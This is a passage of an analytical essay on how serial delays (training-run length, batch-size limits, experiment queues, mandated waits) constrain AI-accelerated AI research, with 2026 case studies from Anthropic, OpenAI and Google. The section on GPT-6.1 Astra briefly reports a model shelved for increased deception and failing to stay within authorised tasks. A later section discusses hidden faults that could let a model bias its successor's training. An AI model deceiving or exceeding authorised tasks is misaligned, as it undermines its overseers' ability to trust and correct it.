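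The spreadsheet is lenient in that it never discards the old model. Davidson mentions that Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, made a version in which each new model is trained from scratch, but doesn't give its results. Progress should take longer in Erdil's version if computing power is divided the same way, because a new model doesn't benefit from earlier training and can't help with research until it is good enough to replace the old one.

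### Why the two calculations disagree

Davidson traces the gap to the length of training runs when AI takes over the research. In the analytic version, runs get shorter as progress speeds up, so a 100-day run has shrunk to ten days by the time progress is ten times faster. In the main spreadsheet, the run still takes 100 days at that point. That fits a world in which AI automates research suddenly, before developers have a reason to shorten their runs. The 30-day results lie between the two cases.

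The calculations also allocate processors differently. In the analytic version, research and training alternate. In the spreadsheet, they run at the same time and share the computing power, whereas in the version without retraining, research gets all of it. Part of the threefold slowdown may therefore come from research having fewer processors rather than from waiting for training to finish, and the note doesn't separate the two effects.

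In a later paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) ran many simulations with different assumptions. The chance of fitting at least three years of AI progress into one year was 57% with retraining and 56% without. This appears to support the smaller effect, but they included retraining by changing N to N + 1, as in the analytic version, so they did not test a sudden start with a long training run.

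Their other assumptions also make N large. Davidson and Houlden give five as a rough median for N, but the median values of the parameters in their model imply an N of about 20, and going from 20 to 21 adds only 5% to the total time. In many of their simulations, progress slows after the initial jump. In those simulations, they assume training runs can get longer again, so retraining makes the slowdown gentler. This may be why the chance is no lower with retraining.

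### How long leading runs last

Training runs have so far grown longer, by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's July 2025 study of 38 leading language models. Developers used their efficiency gains to make better models instead of finishing sooner. At that rate, the three-month run of March 2025 would have grown to about five and a half months by the end of 2026. This is an extrapolation, because developers rarely publish the length of their runs.

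Training runs can't keep lengthening for long, because a longer run has to use older methods. A developer that wants the best possible model by a fixed date can start earlier to give the processors more time, but it then commits itself to worse algorithms and chips. If these together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length t is worth t · e^(−gt), which is greatest when t = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and that chips give 1.35 times as much computation for the same money each year. Then g is ln(3 × 1.35), or 1.4 a year, and the best length is 8.6 months. Epoch AI gives the same estimate, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If the trend to mid-2025 continued, leading runs would reach this length around May 2027.

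The same reasoning applies to Davidson's spreadsheet. If software doubles every month, g rises to 8.6 a year and the best run length falls to about six weeks. A developer who expected this would not choose a 100-day run, so the 30-day results are more relevant than the 100-day ones, unless the developer was taken by surprise and had already spent the 100 days.

Shortening the first run without making the model worse requires either better algorithms or more processors. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that developers used to rent the processors they needed but now have to order tens of thousands at a time, and that further growth requires new data centres and more fab capacity. Adding processors therefore puts the fab back on the critical path, unless the developer takes them from other work.

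### How far extra processors can shorten a run

Davidson assumes that developers can divide training among enough processors, and warns that retraining could cause much more delay if they can't. Developers can use more processors by giving each gradient step a larger batch of text. Each step then adjusts the model more accurately, so training needs fewer steps.

The benefit of larger batches shrinks beyond the critical batch size. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) uses a formula by McCandlish and colleagues, in which a step with batch size b achieves 1/(1 + c/b) of the largest possible improvement, where c is the critical batch size. If c stayed the same throughout a run, the run would need 1 + c/b times the minimum number of steps and 1 + b/c times the minimum computation.

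| Batch size | Steps (minimum = 1) | Computation (minimum = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of critical | 11 | 1.1 |
| Critical | 2 | 2 |
| 4 times critical | 1.25 | 5 |
| 10 times critical | 1.1 | 11 |

If the number of processors grows with the batch, each step takes about as long as before. Raising the batch size from the critical size to ten times that then shortens the run by 45%, but requires ten times as many processors and 5.5 times as much computation.

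In practice, c changes during a run. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found that it starts near zero, rises quickly and then levels off. By increasing the batch as c grew, the researchers trained a billion-parameter model in 43% fewer steps, with a slightly better result. According to *Seesaw* (2025), several recent large runs already increase their batches this way. *Power Lines* (2025) explains that the critical batch size also rises with the amount of training data, so a small model trained on a lot of text can make good use of more processors.

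The other way to use more processors is to divide up the arithmetic inside each step. The processors then have to exchange results after every matrix multiplication, and each exchange takes a few microseconds however many processors there are. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives a formula for the largest model that a developer can train in a given time. Turned round, it gives the shortest possible run:

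t = (20P/B) × 4n × τ.

P is the number of parameters, B the batch size in tokens (words or parts of words), n the number of layers and τ the delay for each multiplication. The first factor is the number of steps, assuming 20 tokens for each parameter. The second counts two multiplications per layer, one forwards through the model and one backwards.

With Epoch AI's typical values of four million tokens per batch, 120 layers and a latency of nine microseconds, the shortest possible training run for a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, is 2.4 hours. Even with several times as much text as the formula assumes, the minimum would be less than a day. Meta took about two months on about 16,000 processors. Serial latency, strictly defined, was therefore a tiny part of Meta's run, although no developer could afford enough processors to get anywhere near the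 minimum. In a fab, by comparison, machines work on a 2nm lot for 34 to 48 of its 120 days.

The limit is tighter for larger models. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that the largest run a developer can complete efficiently grows with the square of the time available. Epoch AI puts this maximum at about 2 × 10^28 operations in three months with 2024 hardware, which scales to about 2.5 × 10^28 in 100 days. The run in Davidson's spreadsheet is four times larger and would need about 200 days at full efficiency. A developer could finish it sooner by using far more processors inefficiently, but it would still take at least about a week, however many processors were used.

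These limits could well be too strict. Using a formula by Zhang and colleagues that allows larger batches, Epoch AI estimates that efficiency would not fall until about 3 × 10^30 operations, 30 times the size of Davidson's run. Faster connections between chips would also help. So the analytic version, in which a 100-day run shrinks to ten days, depends on how batch sizes behave in models much larger than any tested publicly.

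Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found that small batches work better than large ones when developers run out of fresh text and have to train on the same text repeatedly, probably because the random errors in small batches stop the model from memorising the text. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the best batch was 64 sequences, whereas public training recipes for models of similar size use 512 to 2,048. Smaller batches mean more steps, with less work in each step to run in parallel. Min extrapolates that a 70-billion-parameter model with ten trillion tokens of text could need more than 20 years of training to get close to its best result.

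No developer would wait that long. A developer with a deadline would use larger batches and accept a worse model. Min's largest model had only 1.5 billion parameters, so the 20-year figure is also a long extrapolation. But Min found that training with a small batch on fewer processors sometimes produced a better model than training with a large batch on more processors for the same amount of time.

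Post-training has a different bottleneck. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, the model writes answers, a program or another model grades them, and the processors adjust the parameters to make good answers more likely. The model writes each answer one token at a time but can write many answers at once. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) explains that doubling the batch can therefore less than double the writing time, so larger batches can save time even without extra processors.

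### Checkpoints and full-scale faults

Engineers can measure the layers of a half-processed wafer, but they have to wait for the wiring before they can run programs to test the chip. A half-trained model, by contrast, already works, though not as well as it will later. Developers regularly save its parameters as a checkpoint, which they can test in the same way as the finished model. If the results get worse, they can go back to an earlier checkpoint, change the data or settings and continue from there. Epoch AI also thinks developers can add newly bought chips in the middle of a run.

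If a fault is recent, a team loses much less time by going back to a checkpoint than it would with a respin. If the team notices a problem on day 60 of a 90-day run and traces it to data added on day 50, it loses ten days by returning to the day-50 checkpoint. If the fault was in the model's design from the start, the team may lose all 60 days.

Checkpoints can be misleading too. Many developers make the adjustments smaller towards the end of a run, which improves the model, so an earlier checkpoint looks worse than it would if the run ended there. Developers also can't use an early checkpoint to detect a fault that develops later. In one of Min's large-batch runs, the model kept getting better at predicting its training text while it got worse on new text. The best version came after eight passes through the data.

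Small trial models don't catch every such problem, because the best settings can change with size. With Min's improved method, a model with 153 million parameters did best after 240 passes through the data, but one with 1.5 billion did best after 32. A team that copied the first setting to the larger model would have wasted most of the run. Other results carry over better. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, the critical batch size followed the same pattern in models with one billion and seven billion parameters.

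A developer can also avoid retraining by continuing to train an old model after changing its design. OpenAI did this with OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, and later trained a new version from scratch with the final code. A comment on *The longest training run*, an earlier Epoch AI report, quotes OpenAI's result that the new version needed only 20% as much training to beat the old one in 98% of games. But OpenAI could not have started with that run, because it had learned how to write the final code by training the first version.

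## Experiments and model releases at AI laboratories in 2026

By 2026, AI was doing much of the research at the leading laboratories, and progress sped up despite serial delays. This gives some evidence on whether such delays hold back research done by AI. But the published measurements record how much models improve in a year, and a laboratory can improve its models faster without getting any single result sooner.

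### Chains of experiments

Most ideas for improving AI have to be tested. A researcher writes the code, trains one small model with the change and one without it, and compares them. Experiments must run one after another when each result determines what to try next.

Suppose a researcher takes two days to prepare an experiment, the run takes one day and the analysis takes another. In a series of experiments done one after another, each then takes four days. If AI makes the preparation and analysis ten times faster, each experiment takes 1.3 days and the series goes 3.1 times faster. If the run takes seven days, the same speedup shortens each experiment only from ten days to 7.3, and the series goes 1.4 times faster.

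A laboratory with enough processors can run many chains of experiments in parallel. It can also finish a single chain sooner by running the possible next experiments before it knows which one it will need. If each result decides between two follow-ups, a chain of three experiments takes seven runs instead of three, but all seven can run at once. A chain of ten would take 1,023 runs, so this works only for a few steps ahead.

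The time an experiment takes to run is serial latency, whereas the wait for free processors can be shortened by adding more of them. If 400 researchers each do three days of work for every one-day run, they fully occupy processors that can handle 100 runs at a time. If AI then makes their work ten times faster, they are ready for about 308 runs a day, but the processors still complete only 100. Each researcher still gets a result every four days and spends most of that time in a queue. Roughly tripling the number of processors would remove the queue, but each run would still take a day.

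O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that faster researchers still have to wait for experiments and put more pressure on hardware. Both points are right, but most of the limits O'Shei lists, such as cluster time and power, are shortages that money can relieve.

### Research labour and computing power

A shortage of processors matters less if researchers can make up for it, for example by choosing their experiments more carefully. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily labour can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They measured this by the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which companies raise their ratio of computing power to labour when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing.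 The two are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case more of one is of little use without more of the other.

The next table shows how much faster research would go if labour grew and computing power stayed the same, assuming both start out equally important.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
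| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

The first row is the same as Amdahl's law for a project in which half the time can't be shortened.

Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of about 2.6 with their baseline specification, which counts all research computing alike. Their second specification, which counts how many experiments a company could run at the scale of the leading models, gave an elasticity of about zero. On that estimate, extra labour would achieve almost nothing without more computing power.

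The two differ because leading models grew so quickly. In a hypothetical case, if computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages and companies respond by using 100 times as much of it per researcher, the elasticity is 2, since 100 is ten squared. But if leading models have grown 1,000-fold over the same period, an experiment at that scale costs 100 times as much relative to wages, and each researcher can run only a tenth as many. The elasticity for these experiments is 0.5, because a hundredfold price rise has cut their use only tenfold.

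The choice between the specifications therefore depends on whether small experiments are good enough. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few changes that help more at larger scales. Small experiments would understate the benefit of such changes, which favours the second specification. The data also cover only four companies and end before AI agents did much research. Neither specification includes latency, because both treat computing power as something a company can buy more of.

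### Anthropic's doubled pace

METR, which evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

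The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. It rose 1.9 times faster after October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80% of it.

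This is strong evidence that serial delays had not already fixed the pace of research, but weaker evidence of how long those delays are. Yearly progress is the gain from each round of research multiplied by the number of rounds in a year. A laboratory that tries twice as many ideas in parallel may gain twice as much from each round, and so double its yearly progress, without making the rounds any shorter.

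The researchers themselves probably sped up by much more than a factor of two, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR but did not contribute to the report. Progress comes from more training compute as well as better software, so software had to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times faster to double the overall pace. Software progress in turn depends on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the software speed-up, or about four to nine times for a speed-up of two to three. Cotra raises this to about ten because improvements get harder to find. Anthropic staff informally reported an uplift of about 12.

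For comparison, Cotra describes researchers who live through ten days for every day that passes outside. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this serial labour acceleration, meaning that employees do everything faster, including meetings and thinking. A one-week run would feel like ten weeks to such a researcher.

Cotra attributes the gap between the two speed-ups to limited computing power for experiments, but latency would produce the same gap. If researchers used to spend a third of their time waiting for runs to finish, and AI made the rest of their work ten times faster, research would go 1/(1/3 + 2/30) = 2.5 times faster. The publicly available figures are consistent with both explanations.

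Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic also gave its researchers more processors. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not growth in the compute used for experiments. Tadepalli assumes that software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Making progress 2.5 times faster with the same processors would then require labour to be 5.3 times more productive. If compute also grew 2.5 times, labour would only need to be 2.5 times more productive. On this view, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

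Tadepalli argues that a company with more productive researchers has a strong incentive to buy or reassign processors for them. This argument does not rest on figures for how many processors Anthropic added. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary, notes that the calculation assumes extra processors don't become more expensive as the company adds them, which Tadepalli considers probably false. If they do become more expensive, AI's share is larger.

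Barlark also quotes Anthropic staff, whose comments are consistent with many parallel chains. One researcher said people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see what works. Another said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", and no longer on writing code. Neither complained about how long a run takes, but two short quotations aren't enough to show that nobody did.

METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). This would be the most relevant finding for latency, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic also redacted most of the other evidence METR found most informative.

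The acceleration may also have a different cause. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models made a similar jump in late 2025, which may reflect the same one-off change. If so, the doubling is a poor test of how far AI can speed up research.

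In METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. METR counted only active human time, which presumably leaves out time spent waiting for the computer, so the pilot measured the part of the work that AI speeds up most easily.

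### A faster fall in loss

A model's pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts unseen text before post-training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these results, which cover 13 models, but leaves out OpenAI's internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

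The sharp bend may itself result from long delays. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, cites OpenAI president Greg Brockman's remark that the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, combined two years of research. OpenAI had struggled to scale pretraining during those two years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart.

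If gw is right, some improvements waited up to two years for a successful large run that could use them. Because they then arrived together, progress looked slow and then very fast, even though the research may have been much steadier. Since 2022, loss has fallen by an average of roughly 0.05 a year, only about twice the earlier rate. gw considers this the best explanation so far, not an established fact.

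General capability indexes do not show the same bend for OpenAI. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use longer answers, which would affect benchmark scores but not loss. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also does not measure anything a model learns in reinforcement learning.

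Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also discloses that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations each, less than a thousandth of the run in Davidson's retraining spreadsheet. The operation count bears on latency more directly than loss does, because a smaller run can finish sooner. If each processor does 10^15 useful operations a second, 100,000 of them complete 10^26 operations in under 12 days, while 10,000 take almost four months. Anthropic has not said how many processors it used, so the runs could have been short, but the disclosure does not establish that they were.

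Anthropic has proposed that laboratories regularly publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how they divide their computing power. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* explains these measures. The third would help settle Tadepalli's argument. The proposal does not include the time between having an idea and seeing it in a finished model.

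### Four releases in seven weeks

Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026). Releasing a model about every 12 days does not mean that Google can make one in 12 days, just as Nvidia's yearly releases do not mean that it develops a chip in a year.

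By Little's law, a company that kept up this rate and spent six months on each model would have about 15 in progress at once. Google probably had far fewer separate training runs, because several models can start from the same base and differ only in post-training. A company can also train a small model to imitate a large one. The release dates measure throughput. Calculating latency would also require knowing when Google started each model and which earlier results it could use.

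### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest parallel in the 2026 record to a chip that needs a respin. OpenAI had planned to release it in October. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that the company had dropped the release because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November.

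OpenAI does not appear to have said whether GPT-6.2 is a repaired GPT-6.1, a newly trained model or one that was already in development. A full retraining in response to the failed tests is unlikely, because GPT-6.2 was released only about seven weeks after the report, and gw puts the usual length of the largest runs at three to four months.

gw also offers a clue to when OpenAI trained GPT-6.2. From the labels on OpenAI's loss chart, gw guesses that this model, or one with the same pretraining, solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI published that solution on 8 September. If the guess is right, the pretraining was finished almost three weeks before the news about GPT-6.1, and any repair must have come in post-training, much like a metal-layer respin. The timing would also fit a simpler account, in which OpenAI skipped one model and released the next on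 schedule, like a chip company whose B0 is already in the fab when A0 turns out to be faulty.

Users waited two to seven weeks longer than planned for a new model, depending on when in October OpenAI had meant to release GPT-6.1. Even the quickest wiring respin of an AI chip takes longer, about 82 days. The shelved model could run, so the delay came from testing and a decision about safety. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) says the company's stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

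### A waiting period set by law

Some people in the industry want to add a serial delay on purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes a law that would make companies wait before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one, and suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days. According to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

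The argument for waiting is that testing and oversight need time to catch up. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that preceded the proposal, that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. A model can start helping with research inside the company long before its public release. If it has a hidden fault like those reported in GPT-6.1, it could write flawed code or bias the training of its successor before anyone notices. Waiting gives testers a chance to find the fault before it does this damage.

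More processors can't shorten such a wait, so it is strictly serial latency. But the company's researchers can keep working with the previous model, so the wait delays only the extra help the new model would have given.

The equation for growth with a delay gives a rough idea of the effect. The next table uses a three-month loop, about the length of a training run, plus the wait. As before, r is research productivity, and the other figures are growth rates per year.

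| Wait | r = 1 | r = 10 | r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 3.83 | 9.44 |
| 14 days | 0.80 | 3.57 | 8.53 |
| 60 days | 0.74 | 2.95 | 6.57 |
| 90 days | 0.70 | 2.66 | 5.75 |

A 90-day wait slows growth by 14% when r is 1 and by 39% when r is 100. The wait therefore has a small effect while AI contributes modestly to research and a much larger one when AI could make progress very fast, which is when Amodei most wants to slow progress. Anthropic's 14 days would reduce growth by 10% at most. These figures are probably all too high, because the equation assumes that every improvement depends on the newest model.

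A fixed period of ninety days is easy to count, but it may be too long for a model that passes every test in a month and too short for one whose faults are hard to find. Pachocki prefers limits that depend on safety research. For example, companies would agree not to cross a certain level of loss until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects that the usual measure of loss is not comparable between companies, because Anthropic's models split text into more pieces than OpenAI's and so get a lower loss per piece.

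A law would also have to define "much stronger". Otherwise, a company could avoid the wait by releasing a series of slightly better models. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that went through a wait, but they would still need a measure of strength that companies can't easily manipulate.

Other critics distrust the people making the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay, Karpf (2026) agreed that an unregulated race is dangerous but noted that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". A company that is ahead may well benefit from rules that slow everyone down, but this rule would apply to Anthropic's strongest models too, and a competitor with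 a weaker model would lose less from having to wait to use its own.

A company outside the law's reach would not have to wait. In his September essay, Amodei warns of a version of this problem, in which simply not building the technology could leave it to authoritarian powers. The effect of a 90-day wait on a leading company depends on how far ahead it is. A company six months ahead could wait once and stay in front, but if it had to wait for every generation and its rivals did not, it would eventually lose its lead.

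Tadepalli's analysis supports a different rule, limiting the computing power available for research. This would lengthen the queues for experiments instead of adding a wait between generations, and companies could respond by choosing their experiments more carefully. The limit's effectiveness depends on how easily labour can replace computing power, the elasticity that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. If the substitution is easy, faster AI researchers would soon make up for the missing processors.
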